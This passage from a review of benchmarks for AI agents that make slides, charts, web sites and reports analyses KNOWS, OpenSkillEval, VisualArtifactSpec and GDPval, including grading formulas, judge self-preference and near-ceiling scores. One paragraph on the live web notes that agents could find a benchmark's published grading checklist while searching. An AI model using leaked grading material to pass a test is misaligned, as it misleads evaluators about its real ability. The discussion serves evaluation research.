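The team did, however, spend 9 to 18 hours on each task, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours in total. That work produced detailed instructions, graders that several people had examined, and a completed example showing that the task is possible. This is a strong reason to trust that a failed step usually reflects a real shortcoming. But it is little evidence of demand, because building a request carefully doesn't make it more likely to be one that people make. Asking 20 teachers to describe the last deck they made, and which details they would have specified, would take far less time and provide better evidence.

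### No independent human score

Gill and colleagues did not measure how well people do on KNOWS. The human-made artefacts pass every check, but this doesn't count as a human score of 100%, because the team debugged the graders until those artefacts passed. Someone who had never seen the checkpoints might easily forget a photo credit or choose a source that the grader rejects.

The paper gives cost as the reason for not testing people on the tasks. At three hours per task and $15 an hour, having one person attempt all 110 tasks would cost about $4,950. A sample of 30 tasks would cost $1,350, less than the $2,200 spent running Claude Opus 4.7 in BrowserGym with and without screenshots. Even a small sample would show whether careful people complete 90% of the tasks or 50%, which would change how to interpret an agent's score of 2.7%.

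### When the web changes

KNOWS uses the live web because a saved collection of pages would limit where an agent could look, and choosing among many possible sources is part of the task. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues against using the live web because changes to pages can make a stored answer wrong, results are hard to reproduce, and sites increasingly block automated visitors.

Other benchmarks show how quickly changes to the web can affect evaluation. *EverydayBench* (2026) regraded the same agent answers to 77 tasks against the live pages they cited. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the 2023 benchmark Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

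Updating outdated tasks can make a benchmark inconsistent. WebVoyager, a popular test of web agents, had more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of which have passed. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, found that research teams had replaced these dates in different ways, often without saying how. A hotel booking is harder if the agent has to click through eight months of a calendar, so the teams were no longer running the same test.

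Gill and colleagues tried to choose tasks whose answers are available on several sites and don't depend on the date. The video games deck fits this description well, but some other tasks do depend on the date. One requires current share prices, another involves finding flats on Craigslist available within the next month, and a third is about a trip to Washington "this May".

The KNOWS team has promised to regularly check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, replace broken tasks and archive each version of the benchmark. But archiving the tasks doesn't preserve the web pages that an agent saw. Researchers comparing a new agent with an old one should run both in the same week and save the pages each agent used, so that somebody can regrade the work later.

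Publishing the tasks and graders creates a further risk on the live web. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that agents can find a benchmark's instructions or answers while they search. For example, an agent researching the history of video games could find the checklist that will be used to grade its deck. The web-visit checks already require a record of the pages an agent opened, and graders could use that record to detect this, except with products such as Comet that don't provide one.

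## OpenSkillEval: tasks derived automatically from existing work

The KNOWS team spent 9 to 18 hours on each task. For *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) had language models write the tasks instead, and by May they had 677 tasks for making presentations, web sites, posters, charts and reports. They wanted to know whether "skills" improve agents' work. A skill is a reusable file of instructions for a type of job, such as making slides, and it may come with templates or scripts. Anyone can publish one, and the study compares 30 that people download often.

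### Working backwards to a request

Ying and colleagues start with something that already exists and infer a request from it:

1. Software collects an artefact or some source material.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 infers a request that could have led to it, and writes this as a structured specification with plain instructions.
3. A verifier model, which the paper doesn't name, checks that the request is complete, consistent and supported by the source. The pipeline discards requests that fail.

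The starting point depends on the category.

| Category | Starting point | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Web design | Sites listed by design awards such as Awwwards and by product directories | Pages, links and interactive features |
| Presentations | Documents such as industry reports and academic papers | A goal for each slide |
| Posters | Material about products, events or campaigns | An audience, a message and sections |
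| Reports | Public datasets from sites such as Kaggle | Sections and analyses |
| Charts | A list of chart types, subjects and goals, based on published charts | A request and a data table to go with it |

Only the web-design tasks start from a finished example of what the agent has to make. A presentation task starts from a document that would suit a slide deck, but perhaps nobody ever wanted slides about it. PresentBench has better evidence that people wanted the slides, because it favoured documents that people had already turned into slides.

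The chart tasks are the furthest from existing work, because a model generates the data. One example asks for a chart that shows global warming accelerating over 75 years. A table generated for that purpose will probably be tidy and show the trend clearly. An analyst with real data may have to clean it first, and may then find that it doesn't support the intended point.

### A web site for TechPulse

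The paper's example of a web-design specification is for TechPulse, a platform for managing APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). The company may be invented to illustrate the format. The specification includes these requirements:

- The home page has a main banner, features, testimonials and a call to sign up.
- A "Pricing" link leads to a second page that compares three plans.
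- A switch between monthly and yearly billing updates all three prices.
- Clicking on a frequently asked question shows or hides the answer.
- Certain figures appear, including "99.99%" and "50ms".

The agent is given no images for the site. Once the site is built, Claude Opus 4.6 browses it, follows its links and saves screenshots. Automated browser tests check the links, the interactive features and the required content. A model judge rates the visual design and how well the pages adapt to a phone and a tablet. The benchmark doesn't compare the site with an original, so a site with a completely different design can still score well.

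The judge's ratings run from 1 to 5, and the test results are converted to the same scale:

score = 4 × pass rate + 1

Suppose the billing switch changes only two of the three prices. The site passes one of its two interaction tests, so it gets 3 for interaction. If it gets 5 for everything else, its average is still 4.6.

The specification also contradicts itself. Its page plan puts the FAQ on the pricing page, but its list of interactions puts it on the home page. An agent that followed the page plan could fail the test. The verifier is supposed to catch such mistakes, although an example written to show the format may never have gone through it.

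### Published work and real requests

Ying and colleagues can refresh OpenSkillEval's tasks as new sites and datasets appear, which makes models less likely to have memorised the answers. The benchmark's web site says the tasks "track evolving user needs", but they track what people publish, which may differ from what people ask for.

A finished site also contains decisions the client never made. TechPulse's owner might have asked only for more customers, and a designer might have suggested a pricing page with three plans. A request inferred from the finished site would include the three plans, so the agent wouldn't have to think of them. Some requests also produce nothing public to collect, such as requests for an internal dashboard or for a site the client abandoned.

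Award-winning sites are a particularly selective sample. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,572 requests for web applications made to an online AI service in one week. About 28% were for entertainment and 26% for utilities, but only 41 (2.6%) were for corporate sites. Arena, which runs the voting site Code Arena, sorted more than 250,000 web-development requests into seven overlapping categories. The largest category, with about 29% of requests, was work modelled on a known product or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows.

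These collections have biases of their own. People trying out a free model may ask for a chess game out of curiosity, and companies that need a web site may hire a designer instead of asking a model. Arena also found that marketing sites, data applications and consumer products were becoming a larger share of requests, so polished company sites may be more typical than they appear in the WebCoderBench figures.

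Still, the claim about user needs requires this kind of evidence. Ying and colleagues could compare their inferred requests with a log of real requests, or ask the owners of 20 of the original sites for the briefs they gave their designers.

### How the other media are graded

In each category, a model judge rates some qualities from what it can see or read. For charts, reports and web sites, an agent also runs checks.

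| Category | Rated by the model judge | Checked by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | Text and design of each slide; completeness and fidelity of the whole deck | Nothing |
| Posters | Content, design and completeness | Nothing |
| Charts | How clearly the chart makes its point, visual quality and completeness | Whether the chart uses the right data |
| Reports | Writing and analysis, visual quality and completeness | Numbers and claims |
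| Web sites | Design, and layout on phones and tablets | Links, interactive features and required content |

The check on reports is the most useful. An agent picks out the report's claims and writes Python code to test them against the dataset. For example, the code can recalculate a claimed 12% rise in sales from the original rows. The agent still has to choose the right rows and calculation, so this check is less predictable than DV-World's fixed code, but it can catch errors that look plausible.

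For charts, the checking agent reads the data file and a record of how the contestant made the chart, so it could notice a wrong value.

OpenSkillEval does not recalculate the numbers in slides and posters this way. The judge receives the source material when it rates a deck's fidelity, but it can detect wrong numbers only by reading.

### Results

Ying and colleagues tested ten models, whose overall averages ranged from 3.76 to 4.51 out of 5. The table shows six of these models and some of their individual ratings.

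| Model | Overall | Slide design | Chart's main point | Chart data | Report writing and analysis | Web interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.40 | 4.98 | 4.20 | 4.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.47 | 4.01 | 4.04 | 4.94 | 4.03 | 4.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.43 | 3.92 | 4.22 | 4.93 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.42 | 4.09 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 3.79 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.00 | 2.99 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 2.82 | 4.74 |
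| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.76 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 4.25 | 2.53 | 4.73 |

The models ran in different harnesses, and the averages appear to combine runs with and without skills, so the averages don't isolate the models' own ability. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

Most agents plotted the data almost perfectly but were worse at showing why the data mattered. Their slides were often crowded or had overlapping elements. Their reports looked polished but mostly described the numbers, and the agents rarely tried to test whether a difference was statistically significant or to explain it.

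The near-perfect accuracy of the chart data may be due as much to easy tasks as to the agents' ability. In DV-World, where agents worked from irregular spreadsheets instead of a table made for the purpose, the best agent scored only 36% on new charts.

### What near-ceiling scores can distinguish

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.04 points overall. The paper also reports the standard deviation of each rating, which shows how much an agent's scores vary from task to task. For slide design, GPT-5.5 scored 4.01 ± 0.28 and Claude scored 3.98 ± 0.30. That 0.03-point gap is about a tenth of the standard deviation, too small to matter to someone choosing an agent to make a single deck.

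An average over many tasks is much steadier than a single score, so overlapping ranges don't prove that two agents are equal. On making a chart's main point clear, Claude scored 4.40 ± 0.62 and GLM-5.1 scored 4.25 ± 0.69. If there were 135 chart tasks, a fifth of the total, and each agent did each task once, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be:

1.96 × √((0.62² + 0.69²) / 135) ≈ 0.16

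The gap of 0.15 is just inside that margin. Comparing the two agents task by task might narrow the margin, but the published averages don't allow this. GPT-5.3-Codex, at 2.79, is clearly worse than both.

Scores close to 5 also leave little room for a better agent to score higher. An agent would get Claude's 4.98 for chart data if 98% of its charts scored 5 and 2% scored 4, and GPT-5.5's 4.94 if about 6% scored 4. A threefold difference in flawed charts could matter a lot to a company that makes thousands of them, but in 135 charts it would mean about three flawed charts compared with eight, which could easily be due to chance.

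*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. The web interaction tests appear saturated, because Claude, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 all passed about 98% of them. Slide design probably isn't, because the leading agents' scores are also close together but, at around 4, still leave room to improve.

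Harder tasks would help separate the leaders. Another option is to compare their successful answers directly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that judging pairs of correct answers could still reveal differences in ability, though the benefit shrank when the test used only questions that more of the strongest models had solved. For example, if two charts both had completely accurate data, a judge could decide which one readers would understand faster.

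### Claude as writer, contestant and judge

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the tasks, was the main judge, and ranked first among the models tested. It also did the simulated browsing and ran the agent-based checks. GPT-5.2 also wrote tasks but ranked seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a second judge and ranked ninth.

To test the main judge, Ying and colleagues had Gemini score 200 of the same cases. The two judges' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.821, which is good evidence that they respond to similar differences in quality. But correlation is a poor test for favouritism. If Claude added 0.05 points to all its own work, that would be enough to explain its lead over GPT-5.5 but would barely change the correlation. Publishing a ranking based on Gemini's scores alone would be a more direct test.

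The evidence on whether models favour themselves is mixed. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote and graded a test of translation from less common languages into English. On average, each model ranked itself first, and both writing and grading the tests contributed to this bias. With English chatbot prompts, however, the bias was close to zero for Claude and Gemini. OpenSkillEval's published examples are also in English.

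Studies of judges alone also conflict. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models judging work with images tended to prefer their own output, while *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference of this kind when models judged text. Because Claude was also the judge, its lead of 0.04 is too small to show that it deserved first place, though it may well have.

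Four senior researchers in natural language processing checked a sample of 100 tasks. They rated the instructions from 1 to 3 for fluency, coherence and completeness, and the averages were all above 2.98. The ratings show that the instructions were clear, but they don't support the claim about user needs, because the researchers weren't asked whether anyone would make such requests.

The same researchers reviewed the automatic scores and the judge's reasons for them, and called only about 6% of the scores unreasonable. As in the DualGraph study, however, they reviewed existing scores rather than giving their own, so their approval can't confirm a lead as small as 0.04 points.

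### Do skills help?

Agents often ignored skills unless told to use them. When Ying and colleagues only made a skill available, agents read it in about 48% of cases on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 20%. Explicitly telling agents to use the skill raised the average to 94%, though they still skipped some of its steps.

Even when agents were told to use a skill, their results were often no better. With seven of the 18 skills for slides, posters and web sites, agents scored higher on average than they did without a skill. With one they tied, and with ten they scored lower. For charts and reports, the average gain was less than 0.04 points. Runs with skills generally used three to five times as many tokens as runs without them.

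The slide skills show why a skill can both help and hurt:

| Skill | Overall | Design | Completeness and fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ppt-master | 4.27 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| anthropics-pptx | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.46 |
| frontend-slides | 3.96 | 3.52 | 4.24 |
| None | 4.04 | 3.20 | 4.54 |

All six slide skills improved design but reduced completeness and fidelity. The most successful, ppt-master, comes with 101 layouts and 640 icons, which gives the agent good designs to copy. The least successful, frontend-slides, strictly limits how much can go on a slide, so agents left things out when the source was detailed.

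Skills can also lower performance just by being long. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public web-development skills with four models and found that they lowered average pass rates by 1.3 to 4.2 points. For two of the models, an irrelevant skill of the same length caused most of the drop. Length made little difference for the other two, and the skill's advice seemed to be the problem.

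Other studies found large benefits. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), a purpose-built library of skills raised GPT-5.5's score from 53.9 to 67.5 on slides and from 69.4 to 82.8 on web pages. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) tested about 500 public skills and found gains of 5 to 22 points, but it generated the tasks from the skills, so a skill for making invoices would be tested on making invoices. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which also derives its tasks from skills, acknowledges that these tasks don't represent the natural mix of requests. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefits shrank substantially when agents had to search large collections for a suitable skill.

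The same skill can also have opposite effects in different systems. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. A skill's popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help a particular agent, and a skill needs retesting when the model or harness changes.

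## VisualArtifactSpec: meeting requirements and doing good work

OpenSkillEval averages a web site's test results with ratings of its design. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. Each artefact gets up to 50 points for meeting its requirements, then gains or loses up to 50 points for the quality of the work.

The team selected the benchmark's 211 tasks from 322 candidates. The selected tasks cover 72 static graphics, 60 web interfaces, 47 presentations and 32 animations or videos. Some require new work and others require changes to existing work. Each task specifies an audience, a purpose and a medium, because these affect what counts as good. For one graphic for first-year students, the requirement checks cover the samples and calculations, while a quality rating covers how clearly it explains averages and the limits of the data.

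### Points for requirements

The designers put a task's requirements into groups with a common objective, such as crediting sources or keeping the file editable. A group passes only if every item in it passes, and all groups are worth the same:

requirement score = 50 × groups passed / total groups

With ten groups, the agent loses five points for each group it fails, whether it missed one item in the group or all of them. This is a sensible compromise between the step fraction and the success rate in KNOWS. A missing image credit lowers the score more than one missed step in a long list would, but it doesn't reduce the deck's score to zero.

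Requirements for web sites include working functions. An article-reading site built by Kimi K3 scored 30.77 out of 50, the score for passing 8 of 13 groups. In one test, the judge made the site's storage fail, restored it, added a bookmark and reloaded the page. The site confirmed the bookmark, but the bookmark was gone after the reload. Vision2Web's forum test would miss a fault like this.

### Points for quality

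The judge rates each artefact on 18 criteria. The numbers in brackets are weights, which add up to 100.

| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Content (25) | Clear concepts (9), support for claims (9), choice of content (7) |
| Organisation (15) | Overall structure (6), order within a page or stage (5), continuity (4) |
| Visuals (50) | Layout (8), legibility (7), suitable style (7), craftsmanship (6), colour (6), emphasis (5), visual encoding (5), consistency (3), rhythm (3) |
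| Delivery (10) | Ready to use (4), easy to edit (3), traceable sources and changes (3) |

Ratings run from −3 to +3, and each converts to points. The point values for −1 and −2 are based on the assumption that the scale is symmetrical, which fits the published scores.

| Rating | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | An unusual design that solves a real problem in the task | 50 |
| +2 | Fully refined, with nothing worth improving | 25 |
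| +1 | Excellent, with visible room for improvement | 10 |
| 0 | Ordinary, with no substantive defects | 0 |
| −1 | A substantive defect in one place | −10 |
| −2 | Lasting damage to major content | −25 |
| −3 | Severe failure | −50 |

The quality score is the weighted average of these points. An artefact that meets every requirement in an ordinary way therefore scores 50 overall, and one with +2 on every criterion scores 75. No artefact that met all its requirements scored above 75.

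### Hurricane cards on a phone

One task asks for five cards that explain hurricane forecast cones to the general public on a phone. GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement and got a quality score of 21.65. It lost points for legibility, where it was rated −1 because some supporting labels were small. The total is exactly what results if one criterion with a weight of 6 got +1 and all the others got +2:

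quality = (87 × 25 + 6 × 10 − 7 × 10) / 100 = 21.65

total = 50 + 21.65 = 71.65

Claude Sonnet 5 also met every requirement, but its quality score of −5.55 brought its total to 44.45. On a screen 390 pixels wide, its explanations and legends repeatedly shrank to about 5 to 8 pixels. Someone reading on a phone would have to keep zooming in to learn what the warning colours mean. The judge gave the cards −2 for legibility.

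Sonnet's tiny text explains little of the 27.2-point gap between the two sets of cards. Legibility has a weight of only 7, so the difference between −1 and −2 is worth about one point. The rest of the gap comes from other criteria, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they discuss explain only part of it. The pair is also an extreme case, because −5.55 was the lowest quality score of any artefact that met all its requirements.

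The low weight is a problem for a benchmark that emphasises fit to the medium. A set of cards with −3 for legibility and +2 for everything else would score 69.75, slightly more than Sol's average across the benchmark. The judge might mark the cards down on other criteria too, though its instructions tell it to keep each criterion within its own scope. For cards that people will read only on a phone, a minimum text size should be a requirement, and ordinary code could check it.

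### Errors that the requirement checks missed

Another task is to make a teaching animation of the first three standing waves, the patterns in which a string with fixed ends can vibrate. The string vibrates twice as fast in the second pattern as in the first, and three times as fast in the third.

In Kimi K3's animation, the three curves correctly completed four, eight and twelve cycles between the 4-second and 20-second marks. But the dots that were supposed to move with the curves each completed only four cycles, so those on the second and third curves drifted away from the string. A student who followed the dots would conclude that all three patterns vibrate at the same rate.

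The animation passed every requirement check because none of them compared the dots with the curves. The judge detected the mismatch when it sampled frames over time, and gave −2 for visual encoding and for rhythm. Kimi's total was 44.85. GPT-6 Astra, whose dot stayed on the second curve, scored 72.30.

This fault is good evidence for grading quality as well as checking a list of requirements, since nobody had thought to list it. However, the scoring treats a physics error as a visual one. The two criteria have a combined weight of 8, so the ratings lowered the score by only two points more than a pair of zeros would have. Ouyang and colleagues recommend checking that dots and curves correspond throughout such animations. That check belongs with the requirements, where failing it would mean losing a whole group.

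A named audience can also change how serious a fault is. In slides for a research group about ResNet, an image-recognition network, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash put results from different experimental settings under the heading "Evidence at equal budget". Researchers need to know which results are comparable, and the judge gave −1 for the order within the slide. Sol labelled each number with its test conditions and got +2. Both decks met every requirement, but Sol's scored 73.20 in total and DeepSeek's scored 63.65.

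### Adding the two scores back together

Separate scores are useful, but the total lets one make up for the other. Take the sales charts for the board, and suppose the task has ten requirement groups. The plain bar chart meets them all and gets 0 on every quality criterion, for a total of 50. The attractive area chart has the false figure, so it fails the group on accuracy and keeps 45 points. If it gets +2 on all the visual criteria, −3 for support for claims and 0 on everything else, its total is:

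45 + 0.50 × 25 − 0.09 × 50 = 53

The false chart gets the higher total, as it could in DV-World. Ouyang and colleagues publish the two parts of the total separately, and a reader who needs accurate work should look at those first. But a requirement score of 45 doesn't show whether the failed group concerned a sales figure or a file name.

### Results for nine agents

Each agent had a little over two hours per task. The table gives average scores, including the total for each medium.

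| Agent | Requirements | Quality | Total | Slides | Static graphics | Animations and videos | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.51 | 21.01 | 70.52 | 71.73 | 72.10 | 71.41 | 67.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.40 | 19.98 | 69.37 | 70.92 | 70.96 | 69.98 | 65.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.44 | 16.59 | 65.03 | 66.51 | 69.53 | 67.71 | 57.05 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 48.72 | 13.67 | 62.38 | 62.83 | 64.75 | 60.96 | 59.95 |
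| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.61 | 12.42 | 60.03 | 58.97 | 61.68 | 58.32 | 59.79 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.07 | 5.87 | 51.95 | 52.15 | 55.12 | 52.26 | 47.81 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.21 | 5.49 | 50.70 | 52.61 | 55.35 | 51.38 | 43.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.02 | 2.25 | 47.28 | 44.90 | 50.05 | 49.36 | 44.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.96 | 0.16 | 42.12 | 44.13 | 46.55 | 42.83 | 34.85 |

Small text was the most common fault. In the eight configurations with detailed statistics, an average of 52% of artefacts got a negative rating for legibility, 25% for how well they supported their claims, and 2% for being ready to use. Agents nearly always delivered a file that opened, but parts of it were often hard to read.

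The agents rank in a fairly similar order in every medium. Astra and Sol always take the first two places, and Sonnet 5 is always last. The biggest change is that Claude Opus 5.5 falls from third to fifth on web interfaces.

A rule that applies only to web sites may have contributed to that. An agent that delivers no usable site fails every requirement and gets −3 on every criterion, for a total of −50. Two unusable sites out of 60 would lower an agent's web average by more than three points, and Opus 5.5 was only 2.9 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5's lower rank could reflect a couple of sites that didn't run rather than generally weaker web design.

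### How much of the gap comes from quality?

Astra leads Sonnet 5 by 28.40 points, of which 20.85 (73.4%) come from quality. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that agents differ mainly in quality.

The exact percentage depends on the scoring rule, in which quality can vary by 100 points and requirements by only 50. If quality could add or subtract at most 25 points, it would account for 58% of the gap. If agents got credit for each requirement they met instead of for whole groups, quality would account for 82%.

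The requirements were also too easy to separate the leaders. The top five agents passed at least 95% of their requirement groups on average, and Astra passed 99%. With harder requirements, quality might explain much less of the gap. Stronger evidence that meeting requirements differs from doing good work comes from the artefacts that met every requirement, whose quality scores still ranged from −5.55 to 25.00.

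### What other weightings can show

Half of the quality score depends on visuals, twice as much as on content, and people could reasonably object to that. Ouyang and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores in three ways:

- **Even steps:** each step on the rating scale is worth 16.7 points, so +1 and +2 count for more.
- **Equal dimensions:** content, organisation, visuals and delivery each count for 25%.
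- **Separate items:** agents get credit for every requirement they meet, even in a group that fails.

Using equal steps raised Astra's total to 77.83, and using separate items raised Sonnet 5's total by 3.14 points. The eight agents included in all three tests stayed in the same order.

Astra had the highest average for requirements and for all four dimensions of quality, so it would come first under any set of weights. The tests are more informative about close pairs such as Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, which were 1.25 points apart. Kimi K3 was better on content, but Qwen was better on the other three dimensions and stayed ahead in every test.

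So the ranking doesn't depend on a debatable choice of weights. But all three tests reuse the same ratings, so they can't show whether those ratings are right. If the judge had rated every Astra artefact one step too high, Astra would still have come first each time.

### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra judged all 1,899 artefacts, including its own. The judging ran in a separate session at medium reasoning effort, while the models being tested ran at the highest setting available.

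A rating of +2 means that the judge looked for worthwhile improvements and found none. The published scores make it possible to estimate how often Astra gave itself this rating. With even steps, its quality score is 28.32, which corresponds to an average rating of 1.70. If each step were worth 10 points, that average would be worth 17.0 points, but Astra's actual quality score is 21.0. The extra 4.0 points come from ratings of +2, each of which is worth 5 points more than two steps of 10. Assuming that Astra gave itself no +3s, the share of its ratings at +2, counted by weight, is about:

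4.0 / 5 = 80%

The same sum gives about 60% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Astra's work may deserve those ratings, but Astra could also overrate its own work even if it had no preference for its own style. A model that can recognise a crowded legend when judging would probably have fixed it when designing the card. The faults left in its own work are therefore more likely than those in another model's work to be ones it doesn't notice.

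Models can also favour their own output directly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that GPT-5 favoured its own medical answers by about 4 points out of 100. Taking 4 points off Astra's total would put it behind Sol and only 1.5 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Sol comes from the same company as Astra, so it may have benefited too. The medical figure may not carry over to slides and animations, but it is large enough to make the order of the top three uncertain, though much too small to explain Astra's 28-point lead over Sonnet 5.

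VisualArtifactSpec could check at modest cost whether its judge favours models from its own family by having Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon regrade the top three agents' work on a few dozen tasks. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose judges were also among the models tested, recalculated its results with each judge alone and found no strong sign that models favoured their own families.

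Agreement between models still wouldn't show that people agree with their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues leave both human assessment and independent judges to future work. *ArtifactsBench*, by contrast, compared its judge's assessments with those of engineers and public voters.

Because VisualArtifactSpec emphasises audience, its judge has to predict how a researcher or a first-year student would react to an artefact. This makes human evidence especially important, and it would be better to ask some of these readers. For the hurricane cards, researchers could show each version to 20 people on their phones and ask what the striped warning colours mean. If the people shown Sonnet's version did much worse, that would support its low rating more directly than another opinion about the design.

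### Purposes without data on demand

Ouyang and colleagues assign every task to one of eight purposes. Explaining concepts is the most common, with 61 tasks, followed by supporting decisions with 35 and promotion with 27. The purposes make the tasks more varied and give the judge a reason to prefer one design to another. But the team chose the categories and assigned the tasks itself, and it reports no data on how often people ask for such work. Of the 32 animations and videos, 26 explain concepts, and it's unclear whether that share is similar in people's actual requests for animation.

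Usage records can provide some of this evidence. VisualArtifactSpec's agents worked in software from Accio, a team at Alibaba.com that used its own records to build another benchmark, CommerceAgentBench. In *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (2026), Zhang, the company's president, explains that CommerceAgentBench has 107 tasks based on data that include 1.6 million conversations with small-business users. Zhang has a commercial interest in promoting the product, and those users aren't typical of everyone who needs a poster or a web site. Even so, the records show what some real users wanted, which a list of purposes can't do.

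Data about demand might not change the top of the ranking much. Astra, Sol and Opus 5.5 ranked first, second and third for all six purposes that the paper compares when the web tasks were left out. The mix of media matters more. Web interfaces make up 28% of the tasks, and if they made up more than about 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would overtake Opus 5.5 for third place. The web scores are therefore more useful than the totals to someone who mainly needs web sites.

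## GDPval and Epoch AI's tasks: do benchmark tasks reflect real work?

OpenAI based GDPval on work that employers pay people to do, rather than on records of what people already ask AI to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Many of the tasks end in a document, deck or spreadsheet. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise a few. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. In another, an account manager prepares a price quote in Excel for a buyer of medical equipment.

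### From GDP to a task

OpenAI chose the tasks in four steps:

1. It took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector, it picked about five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. To find these, GPT-4o labelled the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. At least 60% of an occupation's tasks had to be digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency.
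3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote requests based on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each.
4. An average of five people reviewed each task, and the team revised it between reviews.

The statistics justify the choice of occupations, but not the choice of tasks within them, because the professionals decided which tasks to write. Each occupation has 30 tasks, five of them in the public set of 220. Every occupation also has the same weight in the average, however many people work in it.

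Experts in each occupation rated how representative the tasks were, and the public tasks averaged 4.5 out of 5. A high rating shows that people in the job recognise the task, but not how often they do it. A financial analyst would recognise both a weekly sales chart and a merger model needed once in ten years.

GDPval also leaves out work that requires proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Each request includes all the context the agent needs, which is rare in an office. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this context matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, which omitted where to find certain data and how to format the result. This suggests that benchmarks with long, precise requests, such as PresentBench and Vision2Web, may also overstate how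 well agents handle the requests people type.

### Comparing the work blind

An expert in the task's occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them made by a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every public task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

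The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. These clues could have influenced the judgments of experts who had a view about AI.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained by OpenAI agreed with experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's agreement rate as only five points lower, but both rates are fairly close to what guessing would achieve. If ties were rare and wins and losses equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, so κ would be 0.42 between experts and 0.32 between the grader and experts. Counting ties as a third verdict would lower chance agreement and raise both κ values.

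The 66% also doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes favour the AI's work or the person's. Such a bias would matter more here than in a comparison of two models, because the main result is how often a model matches a person. OpenAI recommends expert grading and calls the automated grader experimental.

A single verdict is uncertain. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they judged the model's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings. About 29% of the ratings were for work that was bad or catastrophic, including about 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Nearly half were for work that was usable but weaker than the person's.

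### What a win is worth

In the first results, experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be at least as good as the person's. Claude did best on appearance, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting reached 71%, but with only 50% wins. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the best score today is probably higher.

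A win rate of 60% doesn't mean that an agent saves 60% of the work, because somebody has to check what it delivers. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task if a professional tries the model once and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the win rate and H is the time the professional would take alone. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and it won 39% of its comparisons:

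4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate and everything else the same, the total would be 275 minutes, or 1.47 times as fast. With a win rate below about 28%, using the model would take longer than working without it.

The formula treats every losing deliverable as worthless, although many of GPT-5's were usable. It also assumes that the reviewer notices every bad deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. If a board relies on a chart with a false figure, that harm could far outweigh the time saved.

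### Projects that somebody paid for

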